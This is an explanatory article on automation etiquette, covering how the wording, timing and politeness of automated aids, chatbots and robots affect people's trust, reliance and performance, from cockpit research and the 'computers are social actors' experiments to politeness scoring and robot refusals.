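# Automation etiquette: how the manner in which machines speak, interrupt and advise affects the people who use them

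## What is automation etiquette?

Automation etiquette is the behaviour that people expect of an automated system in a given role and setting. It covers how the system words its messages, when it interrupts, how often it repeats itself and how it gives advice. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and grew out of research on cockpit aids around 2000. Researchers have since applied it to tutoring programs, robots, voice assistants and chatbots. They study how a system's manner affects people's opinion of it and whether it changes how well people work.

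A familiar example is the Office Assistant, an animated paper clip that Microsoft built into its office software in the late 1990s. When a user began to type a letter, the paper clip appeared and offered help. The help was harmless and occasionally useful, but the manner of the offer annoyed people. The paper clip interrupted their typing and came back after they had dismissed it. A programmer could have changed the timing, frequency and wording of the offer without changing the help itself.

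Christopher Miller, who began writing on the subject as a researcher at the engineering company Honeywell, defines etiquette in two ways. The first is a code, often unspoken, of required and forbidden behaviours, which people use to infer what others mean and intend by their actions. For example, someone who gets no thanks for a present can conclude that it was unwelcome only because both people know that thanks are due. The second is consideration for others, the conduct that makes dealings pleasant and cooperative. The two senses often coincide, but a code can also require bluntness.

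Cockpits have such a code. Pilots and air traffic controllers train in a fixed set of short phrases. A controller who wrapped an instruction in courtesies would take longer to give it, and might leave the pilot unsure how urgent it was. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, gives an everyday parallel: a loudspeaker on a subway platform that orders people back from an incoming train. The order is harsh, and it suits the danger. Good etiquette, on Guyton's account, means doing what is appropriate in context, which need not be polite or nice. Miller likewise warns that the manners of a courteous butler may suit software for the home and be wrong for a pilot or the operator of a power plant. (An operator, in this literature, is anyone who supervises or works with an automated system as part of a job.)

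Miller suggests that designers ask two questions. How would an ideal human assistant behave in the system's place, if limited to the same screen and controls? And what would colleagues think of a human assistant who behaved as the system does now? In the paper clip's place, a good secretary would learn after a refusal or two that a colleague can write letters alone, and one who kept repeating the offer to help would soon be unpopular. These questions help designers guess what users will accept, but experiments are needed to find out whether users want a machine to act like a person, or whether better manners would help anyone write a better letter.

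### Origins in the cockpit

Miller came to the subject through work on helicopters. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a five-year, $80 million US Army programme to build an intelligent aid for a future attack and scout helicopter. Its software estimated what the two pilots were trying to do and adjusted their screens accordingly, choosing pages and symbols, moving windows and zooming the map. Miller later recalled that pilots found early versions intervened far too readily. The team had also noticed that pilots in two-person crews spent up to a third of their time coordinating, telling each other what they were doing and what they meant to do next. When the aid rearranged the screens silently, the pilots had to guess what it had inferred about their plans.

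*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel. Each button carried a line of text. One showed the phase of the mission as the software understood it, and the others showed the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software itself. Pilots could press a button to correct a wrong entry. The display followed the convention that crew members state their intentions and accept correction, though nothing in it was courteous.

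Eight pilots, in four crews, tried the aid in a full mission simulator in early 1998. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use", they gave the four parts of the display average ratings between 4.0 and 4.4. The aid sometimes wrongly classified a crew as reacting to an enemy when they meant to fly on, and pilots occasionally had to override its choices. Yet all eight left every automatic display function on throughout the full missions, although they could have switched any off.

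Miller and Hannen thought that the display, together with the aid's predictability, may have made the pilots more forgiving. That is plausible, but the simulation could not test it, because every crew flew some missions with the whole associate and some without it, and no crew flew with the associate but without the four buttons. For the same reason, the simulation could not show how much the buttons contributed to the fall in the pilots' workload ratings, from 57 points without the associate to 46 with it.

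In March 2000 Miller turned the experience into ten rules for a symposium that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran at Stanford. The symposium was about adaptive user interfaces (AUIs), programs that adjust their displays and behaviour to the user. *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself* (Miller, 2000) uses the paper clip as the example to avoid, and none of its rules requires a system to say "please" or "thank you". A system should make many correct moves for every error, be very easy to override, and get out of the way once the user has shown that it is wrong. It should not make the same mistake twice, show off, or tell users what they already know. It should be able to explain what it is doing and why. It may be cute only to the extent that this serves the purpose of the conversation.

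Miller's list drew on the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, keep to what is true and relevant, and be clear. Another model was the Pilot's Associate, an earlier aid for fighter pilots by Lockheed and the US Air Force. Its designers had agreed on ten commandments, which they reduced to two: the pilot is always in charge, and controlling the aid must take the pilot less effort than the aid saves. Eric Horvitz had made a similar complaint about Microsoft's Office Assistants a year before Miller. Miller presented the rules to provoke debate and did not base them on an experiment.

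The debate followed in 2002, when the association held a symposium on etiquette itself, with papers on teaching programs, large teams of humans and robots, and agents meant to change people's habits (AAAI, 2002). Two years later Miller introduced a collection of articles in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Contributors included Clifford Nass, who wrote about people's social responses to computers, and Raja Parasuraman, whose experiment with Miller varied the manners of an aid for diagnosing engine faults. In 2010 Hayes and Miller published *Human-Computer Etiquette*, a 400-page collection of studies of culture, trust and software that looks or acts like a person. It opens with their chapter on whether computers should be polite at all.

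### Terms for work with automation

Most experiments in this field use measures from older research on automation. An imaginary aid that monitors the engines of a two-pilot aircraft can illustrate these measures.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide what such an aid can do into four classes of function, which later authors call stages of automation. At stage 1 the aid acquires information, such as oil pressures and temperatures, and shows it to the pilot. At stage 2 it analyses the information and reports that the pattern points to a failing oil pump. At stage 3 it selects a decision, such as recommending that the pilot shut the engine down. At stage 4 it carries out the action and shuts the engine down itself. Manner can matter more at the later stages. When the aid shows a pressure reading, it isn't asking the pilot to do anything, but it can phrase a recommendation as an order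 or a suggestion, and it can shut the engine down with or without asking for consent.

Reliability is the share of cases in which the machine's output is correct. If the aid names the right fault eight times in ten, its reliability is 80 per cent, whatever its tone.

Trust is harder to define. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, calls it the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable, a definition later researchers widely adopted. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Pilots who treat every diagnosis from the 80-per-cent aid as certain trust it too much, and pilots who dismiss them all trust it too little. As an example of too much trust, the review cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated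 navigation system failed. As an example of too little, it cites paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

More trust is therefore not always better. The engine aid is still 80 per cent reliable when it has a pleasant voice. If the voice makes pilots trust the aid more, it helps those who had dismissed it and harms those who already believed it too readily. Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation* that focusing on calibrating trust leaves out relational aspects of working with more capable machines, though the experiments still usually use calibration as their standard.

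Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it. Pilots rely on an aid when they let it watch the engine gauges and stop scanning the gauges themselves. Compliance is narrower and means following a particular request, alert or instruction, as when a pilot reduces power because the aid has just displayed a prompt to do so. Trust may not lead to either. Lee and See point out that an operator can trust a machine and still lack the time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

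Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured trust in automation separately from use of it. Seventeen US Army aviators ran four cockpit-like tasks at once on a desktop simulator and could hand any of them to automation, either on their own initiative or after a prompt. They rated their trust in automation in general before the trials, and their trust in this system after each one. Neither rating predicted how much they used it. Each additional 10 per cent of automation use was associated with about one more point of task score.

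Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the wider literature shows a similar pattern. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. When experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Higher trust ratings for polite automation are therefore weak evidence that people will use it more.

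Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. An engine aid that displays its explanations in full sentences gives pilots more to read during a busy approach. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, the aviators complied with prompts more often when their workload was high, but using the automation did not lower the workload they reported.

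*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* defines situation awareness as how well a crew keeps track, from moment to moment, of what the aircraft, its equipment and the world outside are doing. Researchers commonly divide it into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a pilot notices that the oil pressure is dropping, understands that the pump is failing, and foresees that the engine may stop before the aircraft reaches the runway. Maintaining this awareness takes effort, so it competes with other work. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as their workload rose.

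Manner can affect awareness too. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report of November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 aviators an aid that stepped in when it estimated that their workload was too high. In some sessions it suggested that the aviator hand over a task, and in others it took over the task without asking. The experimenters paused the simulation at intervals and asked, for example, which lights were on or which tasks had been automated in the last round. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension scores averaged at least 0.82 when the aviators decided and at most 0.70 when the aid took over. Part of that gap may arise because people who flip a switch themselves are likely to remember which switch it was.

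### Liking, trust and performance

How much people like a machine, how much they trust it and how well they perform with it are different outcomes, and a style that raises one can lower another. Suppose that two versions of the engine aid make identical diagnoses, but one displays "Engine 2 oil pressure low" and the other suggests that the crew might like to look at engine 2 when they have a moment. Pilots could well find the second version more pleasant and trust both equally, but respond more slowly to the second.

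Some critics have doubted that trust, workload and situation awareness are scientific concepts, and called them folk models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and that all three are distinct from performance. An experiment that measures only one of these cannot replace measurements of the others.

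Guyton's thesis shows that an aid's etiquette can affect trust and performance differently. In an online task, 208 students dispatched taxis or chose battlefield targets with the help of an aid that had either good or bad etiquette. Guyton expected good etiquette to improve both trust and performance. The students rated the well-mannered aid higher on some trust questions, but in certain conditions they performed better with the rude one. One of those trust questions asked how confident they were of managing without the aid, which is closer to self-confidence than to trust in a machine.

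A later article with the same design, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), reports that bad etiquette made users rely more on the aid. This improved performance when the aid was at its most capable, recommending decisions with 80 per cent reliability. Bad etiquette also raised users' workload and lowered their self-confidence. Etiquette affected performance and confidence more when the aid recommended decisions than when it only analysed information, and more in the less critical task.

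## Why do people apply manners to machines at all?

The paper clip's interruptions annoyed people who used office software much as a tactless colleague's would, even though they knew the software had no feelings. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, without believing that computers have feelings and usually without noticing that they are doing it. They called this hypothesis "computers are social actors" (CASA).

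Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on 35 studies of computers, television and film to argue that everyone responds in this way, including technology experts. They took a published finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held.

### The same-computer experiments

Their best-known experiments began with the rule that people soften criticism when speaking to the person they are judging. If a mayor asks a voter "How am I doing?", the voter will probably say something kind, but may give a pollster a harsher answer. The mayor will also hear less varied answers than the pollster, because nearly everyone tells the mayor that things are fine. If people apply the same rule to computers, they should rate a computer more favourably, and more uniformly, when they enter the ratings on that computer.

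*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested both predictions in two studies of 30 people each. In one, Stanford students used a text-only computer that showed them 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and they marked how much they already knew about each. The students believed the computer was choosing facts to suit their answers, but they all saw the same 20 in the same order. They then took a 12-question test. The computer told every student that the same eight answers were correct, and after each question it displayed praise for its own teaching.

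The praise made it obvious what a polite answer would be. Otherwise the experimenters kept human touches out. They used no pictures, sounds or words for emotions, and they wrote "this computer" in the text, never "I".

Finally, the students rated the session on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports an average rating of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.0 against 2.5. Ratings on paper resembled those on the other computer.

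The other study used recorded human speech. Some participants heard the request for ratings in the voice that had taught them, others heard it in a different voice on a different computer, and the rest gave their ratings on paper. The pattern was the same, and Reeves and Nass noted that the voice had made the interaction no more social than text had.

All the participants used computers daily, and many wrote programs. When the experimenters told them the prediction afterwards, they all said they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass believed them, and concluded that the politeness was unconscious. But people who had not been polite would have said the same thing, so only the ratings support the claim of unconscious politeness.

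The experiments also lacked a group with a human tutor, so they could show that people were kinder on one computer than on another, but not that people treated a computer as they would a person. Later studies made that comparison and found differences. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) gave people the same interviewer, labelled either human or computer, and found that participants tried harder to impress and appease the "human". *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, also challenged the claim that people treat computers and people similarly, using a structured text conversation.

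### Evolution and social cues

Nass explained the results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked or took turns in a conversation was a person. Mistaking a person for a thing could be dangerous, so it was safer to treat anything that might be human as human. On this view, computers trigger responses that evolved for dealing with people. Nass saw the same bias in perception, where people see faces in the fronts of cars and the brain handles speech played backwards as it handles real speech.

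Nass later listed eight cues that he thought could trigger social responses:

- use of language
- a voice, even a synthetic one
- a face
- signs of emotion
- interactivity, especially when responses depend on what has gone before
- apparent attention to the user
- autonomy or unpredictability
- a role that people have traditionally filled, such as teacher or telephone operator

He expected machines with more of these cues to prompt stronger and more varied social responses. The text-only tutor had about three of them, and a talking chatbot has most. The voice study doesn't support this idea, since adding a voice barely changed the effect. However, its groups of ten were too small to reveal a modest increase.

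If the evolutionary account is right, people who have grown up with computers should be as polite to them as the students of the 1990s were, because brains do not evolve noticeably in 30 years.

### Habit, pretence and courtesy to the programmer

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, put more weight on habit. They described politeness as an overlearned behaviour, one people have practised so often that they do it without thinking. If that is right, people should be most polite to machines when tired or busy, and less so when they stop to think about what a computer is. Habits also come from upbringing, so they should differ between cultures. Nass reported that Americans returned a favour to the particular computer that had helped them, while Japanese participants also returned it to a second computer of the same brand.

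*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, a 2026 paper, describes a revised theory in which people who deal with machines often enough learn separate social rules for them. Someone who habitually thanks shop assistants may just as habitually give a voice assistant bare commands.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, reject the idea that these responses are automatic. They compare a social robot to a ventriloquist's dummy. Someone who chats with the dummy pretends that it is a character while knowing that a performer is working it. In the same way, people can play along with the character a robot depicts and still know that it is a machine. Their account predicts that some people will play along and others will refuse, and that one person may switch between the two within seconds.

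Clark and Fischer describe an example from Denmark, in which a serving robot brought water to three adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One woman raised her glass and answered "Cheers", though the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then began talking to her companions in Danish in front of the robot, which would have been rude to an English-speaking guest. Her companions never addressed the robot.

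Other studies also show that people differ in how they respond to robots socially. When a robot dog greeted people who were about to guide it along a route, some asked how it was, while one paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. About half the visitors who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and those who did were more polite in the rest of the exchange. In three other studies, 97, 78 and 40 per cent of people returned a robot's greeting.

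Clark and Fischer argue that a response cannot be automatic if people vary so much in their willingness to give it. That goes too far, because an automatic impulse can be stronger in some people than in others, and people can suppress it. The three percentages also come from very different situations: a study in which a robot offered to shake hands with children, a concert hall lobby in Denmark, and a laboratory test of a robotic wheelchair. But the variation counts against the claim that everyone responds socially. If the pretence account is right, only people who play along would give kinder ratings in the same-computer experiment, so the average difference would depend on how many participants played along.

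None of Nass's participants said they were pretending, which Reeves and Nass took as evidence against explanations based on pretence. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, doubts that people can accurately report how they think of a robot. If Rueben is right, people's denials that they were pretending or being polite are weak evidence.

A simpler possibility is that people are being polite to a human being, either the programmer or the experimenter. Both people are the same whichever computer the participant uses to fill in the form, so this explanation predicts similar ratings on the two computers. Reeves and Nass also asked the participants directly. None said they had thought about the programmer or guessed that the study was about politeness, and those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both. These answers are weaker evidence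 than the study's design, because Reeves and Nass argue elsewhere that people cannot reliably explain their own social responses.

People may still hold those behind a machine responsible for what it does. Clark and Fischer compare a robot to a bakery assistant. A customer may be angry with an assistant who cheats, but holds the bakery responsible. Similarly, a student may blame a robot tutor for a mistake and expect the school or the manufacturer to put it right.

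### Attempts to repeat the result

Heyselaar repeated the text experiment in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with 132 people. The computer used the original scripts to give participants the same kind of tutoring, the same fixed test results and the same self-praise. Then 74 people rated the session on the computer they had used and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar left out the paper group because switching from screen to paper might itself change people's answers.

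The average rating was 5.7 in both groups, and the ratings varied about equally. The sample was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, about a third the size of the original effect. The study should therefore have detected politeness to desktop computers if it were as strong and universal as Reeves and Nass believed.

Heyselaar suggests that the effect depended on novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that taught them and commented on their answers was strange. Enthusiasm for social machines has worn off in other studies too. In one, people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. Robot tutors at first taught children more than ordinary lessons did, but lost that advantage after about three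 weeks.

Heyselaar also sorts earlier studies by how new the technology was. Social responses appeared with a talking car system in 2005, a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in 2020. They did not appear with a text-based system in 2003 or with robots in 2021. This sorting looks convenient, because it counts robots as new in 2016 but familiar five years later, and a text-based system as old by 2003. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) adapted the experiment by Nass and colleagues to a robot, which few people had dealt with before, and their data did not support the politeness hypothesis either.

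The failed replication has other possible explanations. Heyselaar points out that people now expect computers to share data over the internet. Participants in the next room may have assumed that the first computer would have access to their answers, so people may have been polite in both rooms. That would produce equal ratings, and the results are consistent with it. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, close to the 5.6 from the original students who rated the tutor on the same computer, and their ratings varied about as much (standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.1, against 2.0). The match is weak evidence, though, because Dutch students 30 years later may have liked the session more. The original result may also have been due in large part to chance. With ten people in a group, only a very large difference is statistically significant, so small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate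 it.

### Chatbots, novelty and human likeness

Chatbots built on language models provide far more of Nass's cues than a desktop tutor did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, predicts that the hypothesis will hold for them because they are still new and their social cues are stronger. It does not repeat the same-computer experiment to test this prediction.

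*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), who found that people's politeness towards AI declines over a conversation, and declines faster than it does between people. It also cites Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), who found that people are more direct with AI and soften their requests more for human partners. The decline in politeness could mean that the novelty is wearing off, or that users have learned that a bare command works just as well. Neither finding shows whether people would hold back criticism of a chatbot when talking to it.

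An experiment could separate the effects of novelty and human likeness on politeness to machines by asking people to rate a chatbot either inside the chat or on an unconnected form. If novelty matters, the gap between the two ratings should be widest among new users and shrink with use. If human likeness matters, the gap should grow when the chatbot has a voice or a face, regardless of the user's experience.

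Novelty fits the present evidence somewhat better. A voice did not enlarge the effect in the 1990s, a robot's body did not produce it in 2020, and people's warmth towards chatbots fades with use. But the main evidence for novelty is a comparison between two experiments done 30 years apart in different countries, and the earlier one was tiny. Politeness towards desktop computers may never have been strong enough to need a special explanation.

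Reeves and Nass used their results to advise designers that people, because they are polite to machines, expect politeness in return and take offence when they do not get it. The same-computer experiments did not test whether people react this way, since the computer behaved identically towards everyone. A pilot who is never polite to computers may still resent an aid that nags, and only experiments that vary the machine's own manners can test how people respond to them.

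## How can the politeness of a machine's advice be measured?

To vary a machine's manners, an experimenter first needs to measure how much politer one wording is than another. The measure has to account for who is speaking to whom, and what they want. "Would you be so kind as to pass the salt?" is gracious to a stranger but sarcastic to a brother, so counting courteous words does not work. Most researchers in this field start from a theory of politeness that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in its best-known form in 1987. Miller's group turned it into a score that a computer can calculate.

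### Face and the five strategies

Face is the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. The sociologist Erving Goffman made the word a technical term, and Brown and Levinson divided the concept into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish to act without being imposed on.

Much of what a useful machine tells people threatens their negative or positive face. Orders, reminders and warnings press the hearer to do something, which threatens negative face. Friendly advice does the same more gently, since the hearer must either follow it or ignore it. A correction threatens positive face because it implies that the hearer was wrong. A reminder to take medicine can threaten both, because it tells people what to do and implies that they would have forgotten.

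Brown and Levinson ranked five ways of handling such a threat, from the least protective of the hearer's face to the most. A driving aid that detects a car going too fast into a bend could use any of them:

- Bald statement: "Slow down."
- Positive politeness, which expresses approval or fellowship: "You're driving well. Let's take this bend gently."
- Negative politeness, which apologises for the imposition or leaves the hearer a way out: "Sorry to interrupt, but could you slow down a little?"
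- A hint, which Brown and Levinson call going off record: "This bend is sharper than it looks."
- Silence.

Softening a message makes it less likely to get through. A driver can take a hint as a remark about the road, and a driver who is told nothing gets no message at all. Speakers therefore weigh the hearer's face against clarity and speed, and nobody resents a shout of "Watch out!" In simulated flights, captains speak more directly to first officers than first officers do to captains, and both become more direct in an emergency. First officers have contributed to crashes by hinting at a danger instead of naming it.

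To predict how much softening a speaker will use, Brown and Levinson add up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the face threat, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition in that culture. A speaker should go further down the list of strategies as the weight increases. Asking a close colleague for a pen needs almost no softening, while asking a distant superior for a large favour needs a great deal.

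### Turning the theory into a score

Miller, Wu and Funk (2008), in *A Computational Approach to Etiquette*, turned the theory into a program. It takes the social setting as input, works out how much politeness people in a given culture would expect, and can then score, interpret or recommend a way of behaving. To do this, it assigns points to redress, the wording or behaviour that softens a face threat, such as an apology, a "please", an honorific, a bow or a gentle tone. The number of points for each depends on the culture.

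Perceived politeness is then the balance between the two sides:

balance = redress − W

A balance near zero means that the wording suits the occasion. A large negative balance sounds rude, and a large positive one sounds excessive.

Suppose a talking pill dispenser reminds a patient to take tablets. The numbers here are invented. The patient has owned the dispenser for a few weeks (D = 2), can unplug it (P = 3), and finds the reminder a moderate imposition (R = 3), so W = 8. The designer gives 2 points each for "please" and "excuse me", 4 for "could you", and 4 for an apology. In the longest wording, the designer also gives 3 points for mentioning that the patient is busy, 3 for playing down the bother, and 5 for "might you possibly".

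| Wording | Redress | Threat | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take your tablets now." | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| "Please take your tablets now." | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| "Excuse me, could you take your tablets now, please?" | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| "I'm so sorry to trouble you when you're busy, but if it isn't too much bother, might you possibly take your tablets now, please?" | 17 | 8 | +9 |

The dispenser should use the third wording. If the patient's daughter is speaking instead, D = 0, P = 1 and R = 3, so the threat falls to 4. "Please take your tablets now" is only 2 points short of that, while the third wording exceeds it by 4 and sounds stiff.

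A listener who hears less redress than expected may also conclude that the speaker feels close to them, feels superior to them, or thinks the request is trivial. They cannot tell which from the amount of redress alone, because a change in any of the three terms alters the total in the same way. One patient may therefore hear a blunt dispenser as familiar and another as bossy.

### Tests with reminders and orders

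Miller's group tested the theory on medication reminders in 2004. People judged how polite different versions would be if a machine delivered them, and the theory predicted their judgements well. The group also field-tested a reminder system with older people, who cared about politeness but showed no sign of expecting or wanting as much of it as possible.

The scoring scheme allows for that result, because a wording can be too polite. Length also matters. The politest reminder in the table uses 24 words to deliver a four-word message, and someone with poor hearing or a weak memory may lose track of it. *Polite or Direct?* (2022) explores polite and direct speech for a smart display used by older adults, on the premise that polite speech can meet people's expectations of conversation and still be reasonably efficient.

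Later experiments by Miller's group measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants from several cultures received directives during a simulated task, and the experimenters varied the wording, the sender's power over the participant, the social distance between them and the size of the request. Politer directives generally made people like and trust the sender more, think the sender more competent, report a lower workload and comply more often. The model predicted the effects of social distance well but those of power less well, which suggests that its three terms are not equally sound.

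*Politeness in Teams*, an article featured on the SAGE Podcast, reports the group's most informative test, which compared college students with professional combat air controllers. Both groups did a simulated team task in which socially close or distant senders gave them directives of varying politeness. Both thought better of polite senders. They also perceived the same request as more polite when it came from someone socially close. The formula predicts this, because reducing social distance (D) while keeping the redress the same raises the balance.

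Politeness made the students more likely to comply and the controllers less likely, possibly because controllers work in a culture of short, fixed phrases, where a softened order sounds optional or not urgent. Training is not the only possible cause, since people who become controllers may differ from students in other ways. But both groups perceived politeness in much the same way, so an error in scoring the wording cannot easily explain the reversal. The score describes how an order sounds, so a designer needs separate evidence about whether people in a particular job will obey it.

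Research on requests between people also casts doubt on whether more redress increases compliance. *Please and no, thank you* reports 12 experiments on polite requests and polite replies. People complied with polite requests much more than they wanted to, by 0.95 of a standard deviation. Adding a polite word raised compliance by only 0.11 of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. People may agree mainly to avoid rebuffing the person asking, which is itself a face threat. If so, a dispenser's influence would come mostly from making a request, with little added by the word "please".

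### When a robot refuses

When a machine refuses a request, it threatens the person's freedom and, if the request was improper, their good name. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argued that a robot should match this "face threat" to the seriousness of the request. For example, a robot would be wrong to chide someone only gently for theft, or to denounce a harmless joke.

*What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) tested whether the human strategies suit a robot in this position. Thirty-one people from a university community, with an average age of 23.5, each played a worker building a circuit with a colleague named Sam and a robot. While Sam was out of the room, the participant made improper requests of the robot: to reveal Sam's pay code, falsify the team's performance record, agree that Sam was bad at the job, or help with a harmless prank.

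The robot gave four replies to each request, so every participant rated 16 exchanges. The bald reply called the request wrong and unacceptable. The positively polite one began "Hey friend" and teased the participant about getting the team into trouble. The negatively polite one apologised and said that it had a duty to remind the participant that "on this team, we don't ask such things". The hint expressed surprise and added, "What a thing to say." The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

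| Reply | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 4.95 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Positive politeness | 3.27 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Negative politeness | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Hint | 2.93 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

Participants preferred the two direct replies to the two indirect ones. Their ranking also differed from Brown and Levinson's, in which a hint is gentler than negative politeness. Mott and colleagues suggest the robot may have lacked the light tone and facial expression that would have made its hint seem casual, so it came across as passive-aggressive.

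They recommend "bounded proportionality", meaning that a robot should still match its harshness to the offence, but choose only between a blunt refusal for offences with material consequences and a formal, apologetic one for offences against someone's feelings. Participants rated cheating and bullying as about equally wrong, yet thought the blunt reply more effective against cheating (5.84) than against bullying (4.74). The kind of offence seems to matter as well as its severity, but the formula doesn't include it.

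The evidence on whether a robot should ever be blunt is mixed. For each of the four requests, participants on average rated the formal apology as more appropriate than the blunt refusal. But they expected the blunt refusal to be more effective for the two most serious requests, by 0.46 of a point for the pay code and 0.81 for cheating. They also thought that its harshness fitted the requests better. On a scale where 4 meant that the reply was about as harsh as the request deserved, the blunt refusal averaged 4.02 and the formal apology 2.77, meaning that participants found the apology too polite.

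The replies also differed in more than politeness. The hint contained no explicit refusal, which could by itself explain why people expected it to fail, and the "friendly" reply was openly sarcastic. Each strategy had only one wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the wording. Participants were rating a story, and nobody tested whether any of the replies would stop a person from cheating.

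### Is face universal?

Brown and Levinson presented positive and negative face as wants that all people share. Critics reply that the theory reflects Western individualism, especially in treating freedom from imposition as a basic want. In societies that value the group over the individual, people may care more about keeping their proper place in the group than about being free from imposition.

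Japanese honorifics are a difficulty for the scoring scheme in particular. A Japanese speaker has to choose between plain and polite verb forms even to remark that it is Saturday, which threatens nobody. The speaker uses the polite form here to acknowledge a relationship. But because the threat is near zero, the polite form would produce a positive balance, and the scheme would rate an ordinary sentence as too polite.

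Defenders answer that the theory allows for cultural differences. It holds that everyone has face and that some broad kinds of softening, such as apologies and honorifics, recur across cultures, but that societies differ in what they consider a large imposition, how much rank matters and how much a given phrase softens. Britain and Japan, for example, lean towards negative politeness and Australia towards positive. Miller's model has separate values for each culture, so a designer could include the expected honorifics in the politeness a setting requires even before the machine makes a request.

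That repair works, but it weakens the theory. If researchers may set the values for each culture after seeing how its people talk, the formula can fit almost any pattern and predicts nothing. To test the theory, they have to measure distance, power and imposition separately before collecting politeness ratings. Miller's group reports a good match with American judgements of politeness, which supports the model for American users but doesn't establish whether it is universal.

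### The problem of adding unlike things

Distance, power and imposition have no common unit. A designer can rate each from 0 to 10, but one point of power may not matter as much as one point of distance. Adding the ratings also implies that situations with equal totals need equal softening. Asking a chief executive for the time might score 2 for distance, 6 for power and 1 for imposition, while asking a close friend to lend a car for a month might score 0, 0 and 9. Both total 9, but the executive expects deference and the friend expects an explanation and an offer to pay for petrol.

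Subtracting the threat from the redress is riskier still. Suppose another designer gives every softening phrase in the pill-dispenser example twice as many points. The four wordings stay in the same order of politeness, but their balances become −8, −4, +8 and +26. The wording closest to zero is now "Please take your tablets now", which was rude by the first designer's scores. A designer may therefore have scores that rank the wordings correctly and still choose the wrong one.

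Designers can calibrate the score by asking people like the intended users which wordings seem too blunt, about right or too polite, and adjusting the points until zero falls on "about right". The score then helps them estimate how those users would judge new sentences, though they would have to recalibrate it for another group.

Giving each word a fixed number of points also ignores context. In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had people rate the politeness of requests from Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, then trained a program that predicted the ratings nearly as well as people did. They found that the effect of "please" depended on its place in the sentence and the other polite words around it. A reader may hear an order in "Please stop" but not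 in "Could you please stop?" The invented scores for the pill dispenser would miss this difference because they gave "please" 2 points wherever it appeared.

Smith, Gorgemans and colleagues (2022) used machine-learning models whose workings people can inspect, and showed that the speaker's intention and the task also help to predict politeness. A fuller model could include them, but it would lose the simplicity that made the formula attractive.

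### Does a machine have face or power?

The theory describes two people who each have a reputation to protect. When a person apologises, they lose some face, and that may be part of why the apology soothes. A pill dispenser has no reputation of its own to lose. *Social appropriateness in HMI* cautions more generally that findings about what is appropriate between people may not apply to machines.

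Miller replies that people attribute face to anything they believe has intentions, whether or not it does. By Miller's definition, even the weather, luck or fate can be an intentional agent. This defence depends on the claim that people treat computers as social beings, for which the evidence is mixed. A safer reply is that the hearer is human and has a face to threaten, whatever the speaker is. For example, a patient can feel nagged by a dispenser without believing that it has feelings.

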